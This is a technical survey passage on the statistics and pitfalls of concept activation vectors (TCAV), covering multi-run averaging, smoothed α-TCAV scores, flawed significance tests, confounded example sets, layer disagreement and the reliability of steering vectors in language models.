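Kim and colleagues had already averaged TCAV scores over multiple runs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this multi-run TCAV, using several runs of modest size, to get stable scores. They divided 2,000 random images into s equal sets, computed a TCAV score from each set and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell as s grew.

Their fitted curves indicate when splitting helps. With R random examples in total, each run has R/s examples and a variance of as/R + b. Averaging s runs divides this by s, which leaves

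a/R + b/s

Splitting therefore reduces only the plateau. For logistic regression at ResNet-50's layer2, extending the curve to R = 2,000 gives a variance of 0.0014 for one run and 0.0001 for the average of 20. For the difference of means at BERT's encoder layer 4, where b is practically zero, the variance is 0.0002 either way.

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting also changes what the score measures. They model the sensitivity of one input, computed from N examples, as normal with mean μ and variance σ²/N. A single run on all N examples then has a mean score of Φ(√N μ/σ). Splitting the examples evenly among s runs multiplies the variance of each run's sensitivity by s and changes the mean score to Φ(√N μ/(σ√s)), which is closer to 0.5.

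When √N μ/σ = 0.4, a weak positive effect, the score from a single run on all the data has a mean of 0.66 and a variance of 0.23. Averaging five runs, each on a fifth of the data, gives a mean of 0.57 and a variance of 0.05. The average is far more reproducible, but its mean is further from 1, the score this input would have with unlimited data.

The two papers also split the data differently. Schnoor and colleagues divide both the concept and non-concept examples among the runs, so with 50 concept examples, each of five runs gets only 10. Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the random examples and reuse the whole concept set in every run. Each of their runs loses less precision, but averaging the runs cannot reduce the error from the concept examples.

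For a class with smoothly spread sensitivities, splitting makes little difference once the sample is large. In the zebra example above, dividing both sets among five runs lowers the variance of the class score by about 32% with 50 examples per class, but only by about 6% with 500.

### A smooth function in place of the sign

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which computes one CAV from all the data and replaces the sign of each sensitivity S with Φ(αS), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5, and one far from zero contributes almost 0 or 1. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, while an α near zero makes every score about 0.5.

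The gradients in a class differ in length and direction, so each input i needs its own standard error τ_i. The class score for m inputs is

(1/m) Σ_i Φ(κS_i/τ_i)

where κ sets the steepness. An input with a gradient of zero gets 0.5. Multiplying the CAV by a positive number changes S_i and τ_i equally, so FastCAV and the difference of means have the same score.

With κ = 1, which the paper writes as α†, each term is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the observed score. This follows from Bayes' theorem if all values of μ are equally plausible beforehand. That assumption matters when most true sensitivities are small. Suppose they are normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation, τ, as the errors. A score two standard errors above zero then implies a 92% chance that the true sensitivity is positive, but the formula gives 98%.

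The other choice, κ = 1/√(s − 1), or α*, reproduces the mean of multi-run TCAV with s runs. To see why, let ξ be a standard normal variable independent of S. Then Φ(κS/τ) is the probability that ξ is below κS/τ. The difference κS/τ − ξ has mean κμ/τ and variance κ² + 1, so the average score is

Φ(κμ/(τ√(1 + κ²)))

The multi-run mean is Φ(μ/(τ√s)). The two are equal when κ² = 1/(s − 1).

For whole classes, the α* score is also guaranteed to have the same mean as multi-run TCAV, with no larger variance and no larger mean squared error around any fixed target. This holds if the CAV errors are normal with a known covariance and the analyst splits both example sets equally, because α* is then exactly the average multi-run score over all the splits compatible with the pooled CAV. For a neutral input, its variance is a third lower than that of multi-run TCAV with two runs and 36% lower with many.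 The guarantee may fail when the analyst has to estimate the covariance.

The table shows the results of the formulas for one input and five runs, for the weak effect above and a stronger one. The squared error is the average squared distance from 1, the correct answer for a positive effect.

| Method | Mean, effect 0.4 | Variance | Squared error | Mean, effect 2 | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
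| One run, sign | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Five runs, averaged | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| α* (κ = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| α† (κ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

For the weak effect, always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25, so none of the methods extracts much information from the data. For the stronger effect, splitting has nearly three times the squared error of a single run, while α† matches the single run's error.

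Smoothing does not remove the plateau for a neutral input. When μ is zero, S/τ has a standard normal distribution at every sample size, so the α† score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. With α* and five runs, the variance stays at 0.032. The variance goes to zero only if the analyst keeps α fixed as N grows, but the score then depends on the units of the sensitivity, and the model provides no basis for choosing α.

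### Computing the smooth score

For the difference of means, α-TCAV needs no covariance matrix. The sensitivity z · (m_c − m_r) is the average of z · a over the concept examples minus the average over the non-concept examples. The analyst can therefore project every example onto the gradient, which gives one number per example, and compute

τ² ≈ (variance of the concept projections)/n_c + (variance of the non-concept projections)/n_r

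S/τ is then the statistic of Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. With normally distributed activations and 50 examples per class, the standard error of the estimate of τ is about 7% of τ, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same result, because the share of bootstrap vectors with a positive sensitivity is about Φ(S/τ). Averaging ordinary TCAV scores over bootstrap CAVs therefore approximates α† for the whole class. Every bootstrap run uses full-size samples, so this may allow the averaging that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend without the smaller samples that Schnoor and colleagues object to.

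### The bird experiment

Schnoor and colleagues tested these methods on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They took fixed activations from a pretrained ResNet-18, fitted a nonlinear classifier on top, and studied ten attributes in ten classes. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds. At each budget of 40, 160 or 400 examples, they applied all methods to the same 250 samples, using difference-of-means CAVs. Multi-run TCAV used five equal batches, so each batch had only eight examples at the smallest budget. They used separate photographs to fit the classifier, estimate the CAVs, estimate reference directions and evaluate the scores.

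The results largely followed the theory. Class scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with α*, whose mean stayed close to that of multi-run TCAV. The rank correlations between α* and multi-run TCAV, and between α† and ordinary TCAV, were close to 1, so smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. An analyst who only wants to rank clearly different concepts therefore gains little from smoothing.

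Schnoor and colleagues checked the scores using two reference directions. The pooled reference is the average of all reference photographs with the attribute minus the average of all those without it. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so this direction can also reflect differences between species. The species-balanced reference is the average of the differences within each species, with every species weighted equally.

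Each method's error was the squared difference between its score for an input and the reference sign, coded as 0 or 1. α† had the lowest error against the pooled reference. Against the species-balanced reference, α* was generally more reliable because its scores are less extreme. For some smoothed methods, the error of the class score against the balanced reference rose slightly as the budget grew. The CAVs were converging to the pooled direction, so the gap between the pooled and balanced directions became a larger part of the error.

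The comparison of individual inputs excludes those whose reference sensitivity was within 2.576 standard errors of zero. The choice between a sign and a smooth function matters most for these borderline inputs, so the experiment is better evidence on reproducibility than on how to score a neutral input.

### The t-test over runs

TCAV studies usually use a t-test over runs to decide whether a score is meaningful. Kim and colleagues test against 0.5 and halve the significance threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses. Nicolson and colleagues use Welch's test at the 1% level to compare 30 runs with runs in which both example sets are random. Their baseline is the average score of these random runs, which is often close to 0.5.

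All 30 runs use the same concept examples, so they are not 30 independent samples of the concept. Write the score from run j as

0.5 + A + B_j

for a concept with no real effect. A is the error from the concept examples and is the same in every run, while B_j comes from that run's random examples. The average over s runs has variance Var(A) + Var(B)/s. The test estimates its standard error from the differences between runs, which contain only B, so it uses Var(B)/s. The t statistic is then too large by a factor of

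√(1 + s Var(A)/Var(B))

The factor grows with the number of runs, so enough runs make almost any chance effect look significant. If both sets have the same size and covariance, A and B have equal variances. For roughly normal scores, a test at the 5% level then has the following false positive rates:

| Runs | Neutral concepts that the test calls significant |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 30 | 72% |
| 500 | 93% |

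Using more random examples per run makes this worse because it shrinks B but not A. With 50 concept examples, 500 random examples per run and 30 runs, the rate is 91%. Comparing with purely random runs helps somewhat, since those runs vary more. Under the same assumptions, about 42% of neutral concepts would still come out as significant at the 1% level in Nicolson and colleagues' version.

*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a variant that also draws a new subsample of the concept examples for each run. The spread across runs then includes some of the variation due to the concept examples. But all the subsamples come from one set, so averaging more runs doesn't remove that set's error, even though the estimated standard error goes to zero.

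Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) also report false positives, in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. They tested colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark" in GoogLeNet, chosen because the concepts seem irrelevant to the classes. All of them were significant under the usual t-test. When they instead used a permutation test of how far the score lies from neutral, 5% of the colours and 13% of the textures were significant, and none were after correction for multiple testing. They conclude that the t-test underestimates how much scores vary by chance.

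The experiment has two weaknesses. The network may really use colour to recognise aprons, so some of the positive results may be true. Pfau and colleagues also changed the score as well as the test, replacing the gradient with the change in output after a finite step along the CAV. Still, the 100% rate matches what the formula predicts for many runs with one concept set.

The average effect has a simpler test. Kim and colleagues note that an analyst can use the size of the sensitivities as well as their signs. Let z̄ be the average gradient over the class. The average sensitivity is then z̄ · w. For the difference-of-means vector, the analyst can test this average by projecting all examples onto z̄ and comparing the concept and non-concept projections with Welch's test. The sample sizes are now the numbers of examples, so extra runs cannot make the result significant. The test measures a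 different quantity from TCAV, because inputs with long gradients count for more and opposite effects can cancel.

### A procedure

An analyst with one set of concept examples, a supply of random examples and a set of class inputs can proceed as follows:

1. Keep the class inputs separate from the examples used for the CAV. Compute one difference-of-means CAV from all the examples.
2. Compute the gradient z_i for each class input, project the examples onto it, and obtain S_i, τ_i and the ratio S_i/τ_i.
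3. Report the ordinary TCAV score together with the average of Φ(S_i/τ_i) and the share of inputs whose ratio lies between −2 and 2. If that share is large, the score mainly reflects inputs whose sign the data cannot determine. Count inputs with zero gradients separately.
4. Resample both the concept and the non-concept examples a few hundred times, recompute the CAV and the class score each time, and report the spread. If several examples share a source, resample sources. To generalise beyond the particular class inputs, resample those too.
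5. Test the average effect with Welch's test on the projections onto z̄, or the TCAV score with a permutation test that refits the CAV after each shuffle. If examples share a source, use one average projection per source in Welch's test and shuffle labels between sources. Correct for the number of concepts, classes and layers tested. At the layer just before the output use only Welch's test, because every shuffled TCAV score there is 0 or 1 and the permutation test can never reject.
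6. If comparability with earlier work requires multi-run TCAV, give each run its own concept examples where there are enough of them. Otherwise, state that the spread between runs leaves out the variation due to the concept set.

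## Checking for errors that more examples do not remove

Variance is the scatter of estimated CAVs around the vector that unlimited data would give. Systematic error is the gap between that vector and the concept the CAV is named after, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it.

Suppose two-thirds of the striped photographs an analyst can find show clothing, compared with a tenth of the random ones. If stripes shift the average activation by s, clothing shifts it by g, and the two effects add, then

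δ = s + (0.67 − 0.10)g = s + 0.57g

If s and g are perpendicular and equally long, δ lies 30 degrees from s. The checks described so far cannot detect this error. Clothing appears equally often in two halves of the collection, so their CAVs agree. It appears just as often in held-out photographs from the same collection, so the classifier can use clothing to separate those too. To find a systematic error, the analyst has to change something that resampling keeps fixed, such as the source of the photographs.

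### The non-concept examples

Replacing the non-concept inputs with a different kind, whose mean is μ_r′, changes the target of a difference-of-means CAV from δ to δ + μ_r − μ_r′. The sensitivity score of an input with gradient z changes by z · (μ_r − μ_r′). This change does not depend on the concept examples, so it is the same for every concept, and the analyst can estimate it from the two non-concept averages alone.

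Schnoor and colleagues investigated the worst case in *Concept Activation Vectors*. For each of three CIFAR-10 classes, they chose a sign, positive or negative, and altered the CAV to push the class's sensitivity scores in ResNet-18 away from it. Histograms of the scores show the shift. A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivity scores, so this kind of manipulation can push it towards 0 or 1.

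They altered the vector directly, so the experiment doesn't establish that any set of ordinary photographs would produce the same vector. But an analyst can bias a result much more easily by drawing several random sets and keeping the most favourable one. In the running example with 50 examples per class, choosing from 20 sets this way raises the sensitivity score by 0.26 on average for a gradient of length 1, which is more than the score's standard error of 0.2. Larger random sets reduce this gain, but they do not reduce the effect of choosing a different kind of picture. A careful analyst therefore fixes the non-concept set before computing any scores and repeats the analysis with a second kind of picture.

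Nicolson and colleagues show how hard it can be to choose non-concept examples. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, then computed CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, using 70 expert-labelled photographs per concept. With random skin photographs as non-concept examples, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. With photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite concepts now resembled each other. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared non-concept set caused this resemblance, and they conclude that the vectors do not represent the named concepts.

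Some similarity is unavoidable with this design because both CAVs start from the mean of the lesions without vascular structures. If the means for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two CAVs have a cosine of 0.5 even with unlimited data. Each CAV represents having one kind of vascular structure rather than none. An analyst interested in regularity should use the irregular lesions as the non-concept examples.

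These problems were hard to detect from the TCAV scores. The scores looked similar with both non-concept sets and often agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still decline to interpret the scores. Plausible scores are weak evidence if classifiers close to chance also produce them.

### The concept examples

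In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether two labelled image collections give the same CAV for the same concept. They studied a ResNet18 scene classifier using ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For 32 concepts, they fitted logistic-regression CAVs on each collection and compared them. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for five concepts they picked at random.

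| Concept | Cosine between the two CAVs | AUROC, Pascal | AUROC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93 | 97 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80 | 83 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79 | 89 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75 | 79 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 83 | 93 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 88 | 92 |

The classifiers work well on both collections, but the vectors from the two collections are almost perpendicular on average. One reason may be that the collections show the same things differently. For example, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's tend to show whole rooms.

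Estimation error also lowers these cosines. If r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between CAVs from separate samples within each collection, then

cos(w₁, w₂) ≈ cos(δ₁, δ₂) × √(r₁r₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the directions that unlimited data from each collection would give. Even if r₁ and r₂ were only 0.3, the corrected cosine would be 0.29, or an angle of 73 degrees. Noise alone would explain the result only if r₁ and r₂ were as low as 0.087. An analyst can estimate both with the split-half check before blaming the datasets.

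A classifier vector also depends on the covariance of the activations, so it can change between collections even if δ stays the same. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means would show how much of the change comes from δ.

Two methods that don't use CAVs also gave explanations that changed with the dataset. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the network's "hockey arena" predictions as a weighted sum of concepts, the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. The other method, which labels single neurons, gave very different labels with the two datasets for 60 or 69 of 123 neurons (both numbers appear in the paper).

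They recommend a concept dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they refit the network's last layer on the concept dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The refitted layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. If the match is poor, the CAV may describe images unlike those the network normally processes.

They also advise against using concepts that are harder to recognise than the class they are supposed to explain. In their tests, "bathroom" was easier to recognise than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", so it is doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first detecting those objects. But the scene classifier had a large training set, while the concept classifiers were linear fits on another network's activations, so the comparison makes classes seem easier to recognise relative to concepts.

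### Disagreement between layers

Researchers often compute a CAV at one layer and draw conclusions about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues ask when CAVs from two layers have the same effect. Let F be the function that turns activations at the earlier layer into activations at the later one. The CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every activation a,

F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂

Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives F′(a + v₁) = F′(a), so the slope of F must repeat with every step of v₁. Only the sum of a linear function and a periodic one satisfies this. Networks usually contain rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero and break this condition. If v₁ adds 2 to such a unit's input, the output rises by 2 when the input was 3, by 1 when it was −1, and by 0 when it was −5, so no single v₂ matches all three.

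The condition is very strict, so the size of the mismatch matters more than whether there is one. For "striped" in a late layer of ResNet-50, the CAVs matched better than random vectors but worse than a v₂ that Nicolson and colleagues optimised to match.

The sign of a concept's effect sometimes differs between layers. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of generated pictures whose classes depend only on known colours, shapes and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at both. In ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

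To measure how common this is, they computed |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers with a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs. With four layers, the result is 1 if all agree, 0.5 if one contradicts the other three, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ResNet-50, compared with the 0.375 expected if each layer's score fell above or below the average at random. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the values on Elements and 14% on ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower.

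Sensitivity scores from two layers can contradict each other and both be correct. By the chain rule, a small step v₁ at the earlier layer becomes Jv₁ at the later one, where J is the matrix of derivatives, at that input, of the map F between the layers. The two scores are equal only if Jv₁ and the later layer's concept vector v₂ have the same inner product with the gradient at the later layer. An analyst can compute Jv₁ for a sample of inputs and compare it with v₂. If they point in different directions, the two scores measure different changes, and the analyst should report both.

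### Related concepts

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also separates examples of another concept. For example, a CAV for stripes may also separate images of clothing. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. Colour and shape were independent in the first version, only triangles could be red in the second, and all triangles and no other shapes were red in the third. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version, slightly similar in the second and, in the third, nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

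This affected the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape, but in the second version "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to have used colour, because it classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly. But every red shape in those pictures was a triangle, so a network that used red as evidence for a triangle would also have made no mistakes. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it uses colour in this way.

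They also found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, and concluded that the network has learned this exclusion. When a CAV is a difference of means, the choice of non-concept examples can produce such negative cosines in any network. If the non-concept examples are random pictures and three colours are equally common among them, their mean activation lies near the centre of the three colour means. The three CAVs then add up to nearly zero, and if they have the same length, each pair has a cosine of about −0.5.

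Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosines between the vectors for related concepts and comparing them with the values one would expect. If the analyst can label the related concept, a regression can remove its effect. Each entry in the difference of means is the slope from a regression of one activation on the concept label. Adding a second label for clothing gives slopes for stripes with clothing held constant. In the example at the start of this section, these slopes converge to s. With equal class sizes, the correction increases the total variance by about half, because the two labels are correlated. If stripes and clothing always appeared together, as red and triangle do in the third version of Elements, no correction would be possible.

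### Position in the image

A convolutional layer has separate activations for each position in its grid, so a CAV can represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by rearranging the CAV into the grid and computing the length of the part at each position. When they used concept pictures with red shapes only on one side, the lengths were near zero on the other side. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. An analyst whose concept photographs all have the striped object in the centre could therefore miss an effect of stripes elsewhere in the image.

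Noise can hide the pattern. Suppose the layer in the running example keeps all 49 positions, with 2,048 activations at each, and the concept affects only one position. With 50 examples per class, the squared length averages 118 at the affected position and 82 at each of the others, where it comes entirely from noise. The lengths are then about 11 and 9, so a map of them would look almost uniform. Subtracting each position's share of T from its squared length leaves about 36 at the affected position and about 0 elsewhere.

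In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders had its largest norm at the top of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the concept photographs, which improved accuracy but barely changed this pattern, so the network itself seems to represent dark borders unevenly across the picture. If position is irrelevant to the question, averaging the activations over the spatial grid before fitting removes position from the CAV and leaves far fewer dimensions to estimate.

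### Adding the vector to a language model's activations

If a CAV for "honesty" is correct, adding it to a language model's activations should make the model's answers more honest. Steering experiments test this, and they show that a precisely estimated vector can still fail to have the intended effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 training examples for each. They measured how much adding each vector raised the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour. The average effect was positive for every way of writing the training prompts. But on about a third of all test questions, adding the vector lowered that preference, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

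Sampling error cannot explain these failures. With 200 to 500 training examples, the cosines between vectors estimated from different samples were above 0.99. An average can be this stable even when the individual examples vary widely. For instance, if independent samples of 250 pairs give vectors with a cosine of 0.99, the difference vector for a typical pair is about 58 degrees from δ.

For a small steering step, the effect on a question is its sensitivity score, so the share of questions that move the wrong way is about 1 minus the TCAV score. An analyst can therefore estimate how often steering will fail before trying it, although larger steps may behave differently.

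Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two classes overlapped little along the vector. These two measures are correlated, and the evidence comes from one model and questions with two possible answers. Prompt wording mattered less. Vectors computed from the same examples with different prompts had similar effects, even when the cosine similarity between them was as low as 0.07. A low cosine similarity between two CAVs therefore does not prove that they will have different effects.

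In his thesis, Braun reports that Tan and colleagues found the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, so success seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Steering was unreliable partly because the models preferred certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". The steering vectors also had weaker effects when Tan and colleagues added new instructions to the prompt.

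The choice of estimator also affects steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with vectors of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, the same family that ridge regression produces. Longer vectors change the model's output more, so they scaled each vector to change the model's predictions for neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the vector that steered best was closer to δ than the vector that classified best. The same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

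For sentiment, however, the vector from an intermediate λ steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts to compute and test the vectors, so it offers little reason to tune λ for steering.

Classifier vectors may steer badly because they include directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this by restricting classifiers to the 128 directions with the most influence on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially and often worked as well as steering with the difference of means.

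*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a related predictor based on 24 families of concepts. The final step from activations to words is nearly linear, so a steering vector works to the extent that this step converts it into the right words. If only a nonlinear classifier can detect the concept, the difference of means doesn't align with the output and steering fails.

Good classification does not predict which inputs will respond to steering. In a medical language model, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the classifier's confidence on an input and the effect of steering on that input. Most of the difference between the classes (88%) overlapped with activity the model needed for its task, and removing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The near-zero correlation is compatible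 with the finding that class overlap predicts steering success, because that finding compares whole behaviours, while the correlation is across inputs within a single task.

### Better contrasts and controls

A defender of CAVs can reply that most of these errors come from badly chosen examples and that better ones would fix them. Nicolson and colleagues do not advise against CAVs, and they use position-dependent CAVs to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

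Matched contrast sets have the best support, although analysts can only control for differences they think of. Reblitz-Richardson's matched neutral sentences removed almost all the similarity between unrelated concepts that a shared pool had created. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching, the gap between the best classifier and the best steering vector remained in all six combinations of model and concept, but the advantage of an intermediate λ did not.

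Using several datasets helps reduce errors from differences that nobody thought of. If each dataset adds its own independent error to δ, averaging the CAVs from K datasets divides the squared length of that error by K. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the datasets share. For example, if every collection of striped pictures contains a lot of clothing, the averaged CAV will still partly reflect clothing.

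The standard TCAV safeguard, comparison with random concepts, is weak here because a CAV that mostly represents clothing can easily pass if the network uses clothing. A better control is a CAV for clothing, the suspected confound. Sensitivity scores are linear in the vector, so the analyst can split the stripes CAV w into a part along the clothing CAV and a part perpendicular to it, then compute the score of each. If nearly all of the score comes from the clothing part, the result is not good evidence about stripes.

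Steering experiments need their own controls, because adding any large enough vector changes the output. When Sadeghi and Becker steer models towards answering "I don't know", they include a random vector that has the same effect on neutral text as the steering vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) argues that claims about steerable concepts should hold up under controls across model families and sizes. It cites a study by Ali and colleagues in which difference-of-means steering became less effective as models grew, so results from small models may not apply to larger ones.

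### Regions and boundary vectors

Some concepts have no single direction. Suppose striped animals and striped fabrics lie on opposite sides of the non-concept mean, at equal distances. With equal numbers of each, δ is zero, even though the activations may perfectly separate striped inputs from unstriped ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar's Concept Activation Regions, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe as based on kernel SVMs, handle this case with a curved boundary.

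A curved boundary should be compared with a flat one on held-out data, because with fewer examples than dimensions a flat boundary already separates the training set. A curved boundary also doesn't correct for biased examples, since a region fitted to striped clothing will still be biased towards clothing. Wenkmann and Garreau also mention adversarial CAVs, a method by Soni and colleagues that slightly perturbs the concept examples to make the vectors more stable, but greater stability doesn't remove bias in the examples either.

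*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) keeps a single vector but computes it from the examples nearest the boundary. The method finds pairs of activations, one from each class, that lie opposite each other across the boundary. It scales each pair's difference to length 1 and finds the vector with the highest average cosine to these differences, which is their sum scaled to length 1. A boundary vector is therefore close to a difference of means computed from boundary pairs.

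Walker tested the method mainly on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with 64 activations at the chosen layer. Each vector pointed from one digit to another. In almost all cases, the boundary vector raised the output for the target digit and suppressed the original digit more than a classifier CAV did. Adding the vector from 1 to 2 to the vector from 2 to 3 should give the vector from 1 to 3, and this held more often for boundary vectors than for classifier CAVs.

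The difference of means passes the addition test exactly, because (μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₃) = μ₁ − μ₃. The test therefore shows a weakness of classifier CAVs but gives no reason to prefer boundary vectors to the simpler difference of means. Boundary vectors also depend on the few examples near the boundary, as an SVM does, so they may vary more from sample to sample when the concept set is small. Before using them, an analyst should compare their split-half cosine with that of the difference of means.
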